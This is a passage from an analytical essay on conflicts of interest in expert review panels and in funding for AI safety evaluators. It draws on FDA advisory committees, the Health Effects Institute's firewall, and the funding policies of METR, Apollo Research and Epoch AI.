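Recusal can also reduce a panel's expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, another study of FDA drug panels, found little significant evidence that members voted for their financial interests. It also found that the average member's expertise fell sharply after Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. One FDA meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

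Lurie and colleagues thought the FDA could avoid relying on experts with conflicts by searching harder, since 7 of its 16 committees had conflict rates of 20% or less. Their argument is reasonable for cardiology, which has thousands of specialists, but less persuasive for a field with a few dozen.

### American health panels in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, calling it a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Tirrell and Christensen, 2026, *CDC vaccine advisory committee meeting canceled for next week*). The members had already been vetted and had disclosed their industry ties. Under the FDA's procedure, officials would instead have compared each member's interests with each matter on the agenda, and most members might have missed an occasional vote.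 Kennedy chose the replacements himself, and many of them had expressed anti-vaccine views.

Medical associations sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge halted the new panel, calling it "distinctly unqualified" (HealthDay's *New Rules May Allow Broader Picks for CDC Vaccine Panel* (2026)). The government then rewrote the committee's charter to broaden who could serve (Associated Press' *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026)). In November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quoted doctors saying that the committee still could not meet and that professional societies lacked the resources to replace it. The health department was taking nominations for new members until the end of December.

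The FDA's panel on pharmacy-made drugs met in July 2026 to consider seven peptides that wellness clinics sell for healing injuries and building muscle. Earlier panels, made up mostly of university experts, had voted against several peptides. The new panel had more than half a dozen members who ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specialising in peptides, according to Associated Press' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). In the days before the meeting, the FDA added several more experts, including academics with no ties to the industry (Associated Press, *FDA reviews peptide injections favored by RFK Jr. and wellness influencers*, 2026).

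FDA scientists opposed all seven peptides. The panel backed the first, BPC-157, by 8 votes to 6, and all six members who had sold peptides voted in favour, according to HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (2026). Had those six recused themselves, the panel would have rejected BPC-157 by 6 votes to 2, whereas recusal never changed the outcome in the 76 votes Lurie studied.

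The health department replied that every member had passed the same ethics review as any other FDA adviser. Peter Lurie, who led the 2006 study and later worked at the FDA, said a "reputable" panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the vote (HealthDay, *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel*, 2026). FDA staff had also raised concerns internally, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In September, the FDA began a nationwide search for new committee members and invited experts to nominate themselves (FDA, 2026).

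In both disputes, the person who made the appointments had strong views about what the panel should conclude. The same could happen to an AI evaluator if its main donor, or the company under review, chose the people who checked its reports. Those reviewers might all pass a formal conflict-of-interest test and still reach predictable conclusions.

### Forty experts and one donor

Suppose 40 people have the skill to review an evaluator's report on whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Thirty-two of them work for organisations that depend on the same foundation as the evaluator. Anyone who wants a panel of 12 could treat that tie as a conflict and apply one of the rules for medical groups:

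| Rule | Members without the tie needed on a panel of 12 | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted members must be a minority (Institute of Medicine) | 7 | 8 |
| Two-thirds must be free of conflicts (Cochrane) | 8 | 8 |
| No conflicted member may help decide (Guidelines International Network) | 12 | 8 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the panel needs all eight of the experts without the tie. If each has an 80% chance of being free and willing, independently of the others, the chance of getting all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A panel of nine needs only six of them, and the chance of getting at least six is about 80%. A smaller panel is therefore an easy first step, although it has room for fewer specialties.

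The same eight people would have to serve on every panel of 12, where they would hold two-thirds of the votes. The other 32 would share the remaining four seats, so each would serve on one panel in eight. A company that wanted gentler reviews could focus on winning over these eight people. They would also have little time left for the research that made them experts.

Experts the foundation doesn't fund may not be neutral either. The foundation may have turned some of them down for grants. Others may have avoided it because they think its whole approach is wrong. And some may work for AI companies, which is a more serious conflict than the one the panel was trying to avoid. If three of the eight do, only five remain, too few for a panel of seven.

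### Ways to fill the panel

The organisers could recruit from outside the field. Ten statisticians, computer security specialists and aviation safety engineers with no tie to the foundation would raise the number of untied experts from 8 to 18. The newcomers could judge whether the evaluator ran enough tests and whether its conclusions followed from the results. But they might not notice that the evaluator had failed to bring out a model's full abilities, which takes experience with such models. The US National Academies also recruit more widely when a committee needs it. *Conflicts of interest among committee members* reports that, after public comments and two resignations, they added a molecular biologist and two members with expertise in sociology to a panel on genetically engineered crops.

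Experts from other countries know the subject better than experts from other fields, but a large foundation may fund them too. Government scientists may depend less on philanthropy, and so may members of the EU's scientific panel on AI, which has its own conflict rules. But some of these experts will have a government's policy to defend.

A narrower definition of a tie would make more of the original 40 eligible. Suppose 14 of the 32 tied experts work for organisations that get less than a fifth of their budget from the foundation. If only larger shares count as a tie, the number of untied experts rises from 8 to 22, with no loss of expertise. Pham-Kanter's findings partly support this, since members with several funders showed less sign of bias. But the 14 may hope for bigger grants. An organiser could also set the threshold high enough to admit the people it already wanted, so it needs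 to choose the threshold before looking at the candidates.

A waiver keeps the strict definition but allows an exception. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a similar approach at the Association of American Medical Colleges, which prohibits lead researchers from having financial ties to a trial's sponsor but waives the ban when the benefits of the research outweigh the risks. The person who wants the exception has to show that it is justified. For an AI panel, a useful waiver would state who the expert is, what share of their employer's budget comes from the donor, what skill the panel needs and whom the organisers approached first.

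Waivers are easy to grant, so they may become routine. From 2008, Congress made the FDA reduce its waiver rate every year, so that by 2012 it could be no more than 75% of the 2007 rate. A cap like that works when officials haven't looked hard enough for experts without conflicts, but if 80% of the experts have the same tie, it could leave seats empty.

A panel can make better use of tied experts by giving them non-voting roles. Six of the eight untied experts could fill all the voting seats, with the other two in reserve, and any of the 32 tied experts could submit evidence and answer questions. This would satisfy even the Guidelines International Network's rule. The risk is that the six voters, who have less specialised knowledge, would adopt the view of the grantees who briefed them. Publishing the evidence alongside the panel's reasons would let outsiders check how closely the two matched.

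Organisers could also pair each grantee with an opponent whose funding or opinions lean the other way. The two would write down what they agree on, what they dispute and which further test would settle the dispute. This resembles the contrasting grant panels that Bero and Grundy proposed. However, opposing biases do not necessarily cancel out, and opponents can agree on something that suits both of them. The method is also slow, and opponents are scarce when 32 of the 40 experts have the same funder. An AI company would willingly supply some, but they would have a worse conflict of interest.

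For reviewing a single important report, a small panel with no ties to the funder that hears evidence from experts who do have ties seems to have the fewest drawbacks. The panel can ask grantees about any technical point without giving them a vote. For routine work, convening a panel for every report would take too much of six people's time, so a narrower definition of a conflict of interest or a published waiver is more realistic.

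### Peer review and grant panels in AI safety

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding doesn't show what proportion of researchers depend on it, so 32 in 40 is only an illustration. But journals and funders in the field face a similar shortage.

If a journal picks three reviewers at random from the 40, there is about a 50% chance that all three have the shared donor. Suppose the journal handles 40 papers a year and so needs 120 reviews, or three per person if spread evenly. If every paper needs at least one reviewer without the shared donor, each of the eight must write at least five reviews a year, rising to 15 if all three reviewers must be without it. Requiring one is manageable and gives editors at least one opinion from outside the donor's circle. The editor would have to ask reviewers who funds them, but could keep their names confidential.

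Sharing a donor may make reviewers lenient, as Arata Kochi feared in malaria research, but grantees also compete for the same money and may be glad to find fault with a rival. An editor who knows about the shared donor can't tell whether it will make a given reviewer lenient or harsh.

When a foundation asks a panel of experts how to spend its money, past funding from the foundation can't be grounds for recusal, because then almost nobody could serve. Ties to current applicants are a more pressing conflict. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and Coefficient Giving both use recusal for some conflicts, and a panel member can likewise leave the room when her own organisation's proposal comes up. But if six groups apply and the fund can support three, she can still help her own group by marking down the other five. Keeping applicants' staff off the panel for the whole round would be safer,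 but it would exclude more experts.

A second funder that wants an independent opinion on one of the foundation's grantees faces the same shortage of untied experts. Reviewers whom the foundation also funds may not want to criticise its judgment. They may also gain if the second funder takes over the grantee's funding, because the foundation would then have more to spend on its other grantees, including them. The second funder could pay the eight untied experts to review the grantee. If the foundation hired them to review its own grants, its fees would tie them to it, though a $2,000 fee is a much weaker tie than a salary.

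## Can a firewall keep donors away from findings?

If most of a field's experts share a funder, keeping the funder out of the work may be easier than replacing the experts. A firewall keeps the funder out by giving other people the decisions that a donor could use to influence findings. The word covers very different arrangements, so readers will find it hard to interpret a statement such as METR's that a 2022 grant was firewalled until they know which decisions the donor gave up.

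### Five decisions

| Decision | What a donor who controls it can do |
|---|---|
| Who picks the question? | Pay for tests of one danger and not another |
| Who picks the researchers? | Choose people whose answer is easy to predict |
| Who holds the data? | Stop outsiders from checking the analysis |
| Who may publish? | Delay, soften or bury a report |
| Who decides on renewal? | End the funding after an unwelcome finding |

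Data and publication are the easiest to protect, because a grant agreement can cover each in a sentence. The hypothetical evaluator that gets 60% of its budget from one foundation would probably be protected on both, since it keeps its own test results and publishes what it likes. But the foundation chose the evaluator, may have suggested the topic and will decide whether to renew the grant.

Protecting publication is still very useful, since unpublished trials seemed to explain much of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom found. But requiring researchers to publish every result would not stop a company from comparing its drug with a weak competitor.

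### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has one of the longest-running firewalls. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers launched HEI in 1980, after the agency's head and the companies' chief executives looked for a way to produce research that both sides could trust. The EPA regulates exhaust and the companies have to pay for cleaner engines, so each had reason to doubt studies that the other paid for. The EPA typically provides half of HEI's main funding and the companies the other half.

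The sponsors agree on who sits on HEI's board, but the board appoints two scientific committees without the sponsors' approval. The Research Committee chooses the studies, and the Review Committee judges the results. Separating these jobs helps because people who chose a study have a reason to think well of it.

HigherGov, a database of government awards, describes the process that the EPA's current grant pays for. HEI expects to issue one call for proposals a year. Outside experts assess the applications, the Research Committee selects from them, and the board gives final approval after reviewing how the committee chose. When a study ends, the Review Committee writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the results, whether positive or negative, with the commentary.

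Sponsors can't choose who studies a subject, but they keep some influence over which subjects HEI takes up. HEI consulted them, along with other officials, companies and nongovernmental organisations, when it drew up its *Strategic Plan 2025-2030* (2025).

The sponsors also control renewal. The EPA's $15 million grant runs from September 2025 to August 2030, but federal agencies can end grants early, and the EPA cancelled hundreds of others in 2025. HEI's best protection may be that its two groups of sponsors usually hope for different findings. If one group left after an unwelcome report, the other would still pay half the budget and would not object to the report. HEI would far exceed the accountants' 15% limit, yet it may be safer than an evaluator with seven equal donors who all want the same result.

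That protection would weaken if the EPA and the vehicle makers came to want the same findings. HigherGov's record of the grant lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs", along with clean air, among the agency goals the grant serves.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's most famous project began with a dispute over two studies. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study, which used American Cancer Society data on about 552,000 adults, found a difference of 17%.

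In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles in the air. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted to see the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent check, which its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes in detail.

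HEI's board first appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone involved in the original studies or related ones, but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the EPA's limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence.

The panel then invited teams to compete for the job, and 13 applied. It assessed their skills and their ability to be independent and critical, and checked the best few for conflicts of interest. The conflicts it looked for were research meant to support one side of the argument over the limits, close collaboration with the original researchers, and a role in writing the EPA's own review of the science. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

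Under a written agreement, the original researchers kept ownership of the data, and Krewski's team agreed to work in a secure computing facility, share nothing without written consent, and return or dispose of its copies at the end. The original researchers explained their methods and commented on the plan, but took no part in the new analysis. A similar agreement could let an outside team check an AI evaluator's work when the evaluator's test questions are too dangerous to publish.

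Krewski's team got almost the same results as the original researchers: 28% instead of 26% for the six cities, and 18% instead of 17% for the larger study. The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school.

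A separate panel from the Review Committee assessed all this, and HEI published its commentary and the original researchers' comments in the same volume. The report did not go through the EPA's review process, and the companies did not review it.

The main finding supported the EPA's case, and the companies kept paying. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page lists 24 vehicle and engine makers, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, as well as Coefficient Giving under its old name, Open Philanthropy. One case can't prove that the firewall works, since the original studies may simply have been sound, and it doesn't show how HEI would have fared if the reanalysis had undermined the EPA's case. But critics of the studies helped oversee the reanalysis before anyone knew the result, which made the result much harder to dismiss as one side's work.

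### Three arrangements with parts missing

In 1954, American cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to pay for research into smoking and health. They created a body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, whose board of respected scientists awarded grants to university researchers. Much of the money went to research on the general biology of disease, and for decades the companies cited the programme as evidence that the link between smoking and cancer was still unsettled.

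The companies' lawyers also chose "special projects" without going through the scientific board, often to find evidence or witnesses for lawsuits. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to smoke under a contract with the council, said its representatives told him he would get no more money if he described the animals' growths as cancer. The scientists on the board chose the researchers for ordinary grants, but the council had no reliable protection for the choice of questions, publication or renewal. The companies closed the council as part of legal settlements in 1998.

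The firewall in the alcohol trial that NIH ended in 2018 came too late. The trial was meant to test whether a daily drink protects against heart disease and diabetes. NIH's alcohol institute expected to contribute $20 million over ten years, and private donors pledged $67.7 million, or 77% of the total, according to MDedge. The donors were Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard (MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question*). Their money went through a separate foundation that handles private gifts to NIH.

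An NIH working group found that the institute's senior staff and a few outside scientists, including the trial's future leader, had corresponded often with the alcohol industry. MDedge reported that they did so before the foundation became involved and before NIH invited applications. Scientific American described a 2015 email in which staff suggested telling companies that "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe". The working group concluded that such contacts appeared to intentionally bias how the trial's premise was framed (*$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018)).

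The working group also criticised the trial's main outcome, which left out heart failure, so the trial could "show benefits while missing harms" (quoted in Cardiology Today, 2018). The investigators did plan to record heart failure and cancer as possible harms, and they later defended the design in print. But they had chosen the number of participants to detect a change in the main outcome. NIH suspended the trial after it had enrolled 105 of a planned 7,800 people, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology.

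NIH's review found that the foundation had "conducted its role appropriately" (Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018)). But the foundation could do nothing about the choice of question and researchers, because the donors already had a good idea of both by the time the money reached it.

In 2017, Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation said it would choose its own research, own its data and publish freely. Within weeks, the World Health Organization refused to work with it and urged governments to do the same. In January 2018, the deans of 17 American and Canadian public health schools said they would not accept the foundation's money.

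The firewall here did not cover the choice of research question or the renewal of funding. The foundation's purpose included helping smokers switch to less harmful products, which Philip Morris sells. The company was also the sole funder, and in 2020 it cut its pledge roughly in half. Many critics also did not want a company that still sold cigarettes to gain respectability by paying for health research, and no firewall could have prevented that.

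### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Italy funds independent drug studies with companies' money without letting the companies decide whether to renew the funding. Since the mid-2000s, drug companies there have had to pay 5% of what they spend promoting drugs to doctors into a fund run by the national medicines agency, and part of that fund pays for the studies. A company that spends €10 million on this promotion owes €500,000 whether or not it likes the studies' results.

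The agency sets the topics, scientific reviewers assess the proposals, and the companies have no say in either. This lets researchers ask questions that a company would avoid. In the Short-HER trial, for example, about 1,250 women with breast cancer received the drug trastuzumab for either nine weeks or the usual year. The manufacturer had little reason to test a course that would sell much less of its drug. The trial could not show that the shorter course worked as well, although it was easier on the heart.

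The levy replaces dependence on companies with dependence on the government. A public agency may prefer studies that could save the health service money, and the Italian agency has not called for proposals every year. A levy also needs a law, but foundations fund AI evaluation voluntarily, so any limit on their control over renewal has to come from their own promises.

### Making a donor's promise last

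Suppose the hypothetical evaluator publishes a finding that its main foundation dislikes, and the foundation, which normally gives $6 million a year, then pays only what it has already promised. The table compares yearly renewal with two binding commitments that begin in 2027. One covers a fixed five years. The other is a rolling commitment, in which the foundation adds a year each January to keep five years of funding promised.

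| Year of the unwelcome finding | Still guaranteed after that year: yearly renewal | Fixed five years | Rolling five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0 | $24 million | $24 million |
| 2028 | $0 | $18 million | $24 million |
| 2029 | $0 | $12 million | $24 million |
| 2030 | $0 | $6 million | $24 million |
| 2031 | $0 | $0 | $24 million |

Under yearly renewal, the evaluator would start the next year with $4 million to cover $10 million of costs. Under the fixed commitment, a report in 2027 would not reduce its funding until 2032, so it would have four years to find other donors. But in 2031, its director would be in the same position as one who applies for money every year, and may be tempted to save difficult reports for the start of a grant.

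The rolling commitment avoids this, and the foundation pays the same $6 million a year as long as both sides are happy. But the foundation would owe $24 million to an evaluator whose work had become poor. It could reserve the right to stop paying for fraud, or if the evaluator gave up testing models. Someone other than the foundation would then have to decide whether either had happened, because otherwise the foundation could use the exception to punish unwelcome findings.

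A long grant also needs to be unrestricted. If the foundation promises $30 million over five years for tests of biological risks, the staff who run those tests have secure jobs, but the foundation has chosen the evaluator's main question for those five years.

An endowment ends the need for renewal. An evaluator that spent 4% of its endowment a year would need $150 million to replace the foundation's grant, as much as the foundation would otherwise give in 25 years. Few donors would pay that for one organisation. Nobody could easily close an endowed evaluator that did bad work. The evaluator would also need to sell any AI company shares donated to the endowment.

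Guaranteed wind-down money is a cheaper option, because the foundation would set aside $6 million once instead of committing to pay $24 million. A third party could hold the money and pay it to the evaluator if the foundation stopped its funding for any reason. The payment would cover the evaluator's full budget for one more year, so it could finish its reports and look for new donors.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World received similar wind-down money. Philip Morris ended its pledge in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation later changed its name and said it would take no more tobacco money. But the company agreed to that payment only as it was leaving. Wind-down money protects an evaluator's judgment only if staff know about it before they write their reports.

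### Pooled funds and hidden donors

Donors can also give through a pooled fund, which makes each of them less important to any one recipient. Suppose ten donors each put $2 million a year into a fund that gives the evaluator $6 million. If one donor takes offence and leaves, the fund shrinks by a tenth. If the fund then cuts every grant by the same proportion, the evaluator loses $600,000. It would lose the full $6 million if a single foundation had funded it directly and left.

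The fund's managers could still end the whole grant, so their independence matters more than the number of donors. Donors who appoint the managers, see the applications or earmark their gifts keep much of the control they appear to give up. HEI is in effect a pooled fund, and its sponsors had to agree on a board that neither side could appoint alone. Donors who all share the same outlook don't check each other in this way.

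An evaluator could also hide donors' names from the people who test models, while the board and the finance office would still know who gave what. This might work with dozens of medium-sized donors, but if one foundation paid 60% of the budget, the staff would guess which one, especially in a small field where people talk about their grants.

Hiding donors' names from staff also conflicts with disclosure. If each report names its main funder so that readers can judge the report with that in mind, the staff will learn the name too. An outside auditor could hold the list and check it for donors with a stake in the company under test, but readers would have to trust the auditor. Openness seems the better choice for an evaluator with few donors, because secrecy is least likely to work and readers most need to know who the donors are.

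### Anticipation and like-minded researchers

A firewall can prevent a donor from commenting on an evaluator's drafts, but it can't prevent staff from anticipating those comments as they write. Staff can learn what the donor thinks by reading the donor's essays and seeing which groups have lost their grants.

Staff will shade a finding in this way only if they have an idea of what the donor wants and something to lose. Long commitments and wind-down money reduce what they can lose. Sponsors with opposing interests are harder to please all at once, so guessing what they want gives staff little guidance. HEI's researchers, for example, know that a finding welcome to the EPA may annoy the vehicle makers. An evaluator with one donor has only the protection of long commitments and wind-down money, and even that fails if its staff hope to work for the donor's other grantees one day.

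A donor also doesn't need to apply pressure if it picks people who already agree with it. The firewalls that foundations usually offer don't prevent this, because they take effect only after the foundation has chosen whom to fund. Under the five-part test, such a grant fails on the choice of researchers even if it passes the other four parts.

An independent committee could choose instead, but someone has to appoint the committee. HEI dealt with this by having sponsors with opposing interests agree on the board. An equivalent for AI might need AI companies and their critics to agree on a board. Failing that, a foundation could pay for a second team that doubts the foundation's views and give both teams the same access to the data.

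Donors can fairly reply that they often know a field well, and that a committee acceptable to everyone may avoid unusual ideas. In its early years, AI safety research depended on a few donors who backed people most experts ignored. This is a good reason to let donors choose freely when they fund exploratory research, but a weaker one when they fund an evaluation of a particular company's model, because other people have to rely on the evaluation and may not share the donor's confidence in the evaluator.

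### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created a pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, with three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The four companies had just set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial sum at over $10 million, and the total later reached $12 million.

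The fund began with a partial firewall. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it with advice from a committee that included independent experts, AI company experts and people with grantmaking experience. For the first round, the fund invited researchers to apply and promised to make the results public, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It would fund only research on models already deployed, so grantees could not use the money to test models before release.

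In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. Member companies pay for the Forum through fees. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, who work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies therefore now oversee the organisation that manages grants to people who may test their models. The philanthropic donors' money doesn't change this, because those donors have no seats on the board.

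The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. In its second, in November 2025, it gave over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The 11 included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, which designs tests of biological risks (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Meridian was still in charge of the fund when it invited those proposals in late 2024, but the Forum made the awards.

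After two rounds of grants, the fund has at most $2.8 million left. By August 2026, it had announced no third round, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page said the remaining money would go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. Under the five-part test, the fund no longer has independent protection for the choice of questions and researchers. Renewal is less of a worry because the grants are small. The second-round average, about $470,000, would be less than 5% of the hypothetical evaluator's budget.

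The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, funded a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological procedures. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an independent board of biosafety and security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. Some findings may be too dangerous to publish in full, and the board allows someone other than the funders to make that judgment, provided the funders don't control who sits on it.

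The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger pooled fund, the Alignment Project, and selects its grantees. In February 2026 the fund awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. It had over £27 million, and OpenAI gave about a fifth of that, £5.6 million (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft also contribute, as do other governments and philanthropies (Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*).

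OpenAI said its money would not influence how the project selects grants (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). That promise is easier to believe than it would be from a founding donor, because the institute already had a selection process when OpenAI joined. But the institute also depends on AI companies for access to the unreleased models it tests.

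## What rules have AI safety evaluators and their funders set for themselves?

METR and Apollo Research both test advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, but they disagree about who should pay. METR is funded by donations and turns down money from AI companies, while Apollo asks the companies to pay market rates.

### METR's ban on company money

METR has not accepted funding from any AI company, although it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial assessments of their risks. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and donors provide the rest. METR promises that when it assesses a company, it will reduce its own conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the others in the report itself.

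METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover gifts from donor-advised funds, which rich people often use. These are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money but nearly always follows the donor's wishes. Without those words, an Anthropic employee could put shares into such an account and ask the charity to send METR the proceeds.

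In 2025, METR was still open to gifts from these employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR acknowledged at the time that this gave it conflicting incentives. By mid-September 2026 it was refusing employees' money, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

The old rule barred donations from executives, who might have been able to punish METR by cutting off its access to models. But a junior engineer with no control over access can own millions of dollars of shares. Under the old limit, an evaluator with a $10 million budget could have taken $4.9 million from one company's engineers, all of whom would lose money if the evaluator's report hurt the share price.

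The stricter rule reduces the money an evaluator can raise. METR recruits people who could work at AI companies, so it has to compete with what those companies pay, and in 2025 it said that fundraising limited its hiring. Anthropic's employees may soon be among the field's largest donors. METR can probably afford to do without their donations, since it announced in August 2026, according to Infobae, that it had raised $71 million in six months. An evaluator that struggles to pay its staff would find the same rule much harder to adopt.

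People with a financial stake in AI companies can still fund METR in some ways. An engineer who resigns can donate within days while still owning the company's shares. A current employee can give to one of the pooled funds that support METR, such as Longview Philanthropy's, and if the fund's managers choose METR on their own, the employee hasn't directed the gift. Investors who don't work for an AI company can give directly. METR's *Why donate?* attributes the organization's independence to "a wide range of independent donors" but has no rule about donors who own AI shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the September 2026 accusations against METR over such donors.

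METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It calls the free tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) "significant" but doesn't state their dollar value. If the hypothetical evaluator received the same free tokens and they were worth $1 million a year, AI companies would be giving it the equivalent of a tenth of its budget.

If METR paid for the tokens, donors' money would go to the companies, and METR would still have access dependence, meaning an evaluator's reliance on the company it assesses for models, data, staff time or permission to publish. Nobody can buy access to an unreleased model without the company's consent. Accepting free tokens therefore seems reasonable, but METR could state in each report what they would have cost.

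### Apollo's case for charging

Apollo Research argues that evaluation should become an established industry in which companies pay evaluators fairly. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for fair market value, at least until the field has developed better arrangements. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on an evaluation's result, or work that would misrepresent its research. Staff with a financial interest in a company must not take part in evaluating it.

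Apollo also refuses separate grants and investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This is a sensible addition, because outsiders can compare a fee with the going rate, so an overpayment is easier to hide in a grant. If evaluations normally cost $400,000, a company that paid $1 million for one would attract attention. If it paid $400,000 and added a $600,000 research grant, the extra money could pass as an ordinary donation.

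The ban doesn't cover everything that AI companies help to fund. Apollo received a grant from the AI Safety Fund in the same month it published these rules. The ban seems to allow this grant because the Frontier Model Forum, which awarded it, isn't a company that Apollo tests.

There are good arguments for charging AI companies for evaluations. Fees make the companies pay for checks on their own products, and leave donations for research that no company would buy. Fee income can grow as companies release more models, whereas a foundation may decide to spend its money on something else. An evaluator with five corporate clients also doesn't have to worry about what one foundation thinks of it.

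Apollo bans fees that depend on an evaluation's result, but it still has a financial reason to please clients who might hire it again. If a company orders four evaluations a year at $500,000 each, the evaluator earns the same $500,000 whether its report is harsh or kind, but a harsh report could lose it $2 million of work the following year. Apollo can recuse an analyst who owns OpenAI shares, but that doesn't remove its own interest in winning OpenAI's next contract.

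The medical evidence is a stronger argument against fees than against donations, because most of it concerns companies that pay for tests of their own products. Drug companies often have more control over a trial than Apollo's clients need to have over an evaluation, so fees may bias Apollo's evaluations less. Pham-Kanter's study of FDA advisers suggests that having rival clients could reduce the bias further. But there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and five equal clients would each pay 20% of the fees, above the 15% at which auditors of listed companies need extra checks.

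Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator with one modest contract from the company would probably meet that standard, but one with four a year might not.

Apollo Research gives every new project its highest level of secrecy by default, and staff have to justify sharing it more widely. This is a reasonable precaution for research that could help someone misuse a model, but outsiders may not learn about tests that Apollo ran and didn't publish. Unpublished tests were also the main problem with the drug trials Oostrom studied. Apollo could reduce this problem by publishing a yearly count of the evaluations it ran and how many it released.

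Fees seem acceptable when the company is the main reader and wants to find faults before customers do. Donations are better when the public relies on a report to decide whether to believe a company's safety claims, provided the donors have no stake in the company.

Governments can also fund evaluations. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so it can test a model without a foundation's grant or a company's fee. But ministers control the institute's budget, and those who want AI companies to invest in Britain may not welcome a damaging report. The institute also helps fund METR, which may be a better use of public money than funding a single state evaluator, since METR could survive the loss of one government grant.

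### Epoch AI's contracts and investments

Epoch AI gets most of its known funding from Coefficient Giving, but it also works for AI companies and owns AI stocks. Before accepting a client, it considers whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether Epoch will learn something from the work, and whether Epoch can publish the work with full editorial independence. It makes some exceptions on publication, such as when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It charges at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients.

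Epoch's diversified portfolio includes investments in semiconductor and AI companies. Epoch reasons that these investments will gain most if AI becomes very important, which is when its research will be most needed. This hedge is sensible for a research group, but it gives Epoch, as an evaluator, some financial reason to prefer impressive scores, because its benchmark results can affect what investors think AI companies are worth.

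How much this matters depends on the size of the holdings, which Epoch doesn't disclose. An ordinary index fund would also hold shares in many of the same companies. But if Epoch bought Anthropic's shares directly, it would fail Anthropic's test for evaluators.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's current disclosure promises came out of a dispute over FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems with anyone else, and its permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

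More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them into online editors, in case they leaked. Epoch told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it, and told others nothing about the funding. The Decoder reported that most believed only Epoch would use their work.

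Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name the company before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but had not received permission when it made the announcement. The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. Leading models scored less than 2% on FrontierMath at the time, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. A fifth version of the paper, posted that day, thanked OpenAI for its support but did not explain that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

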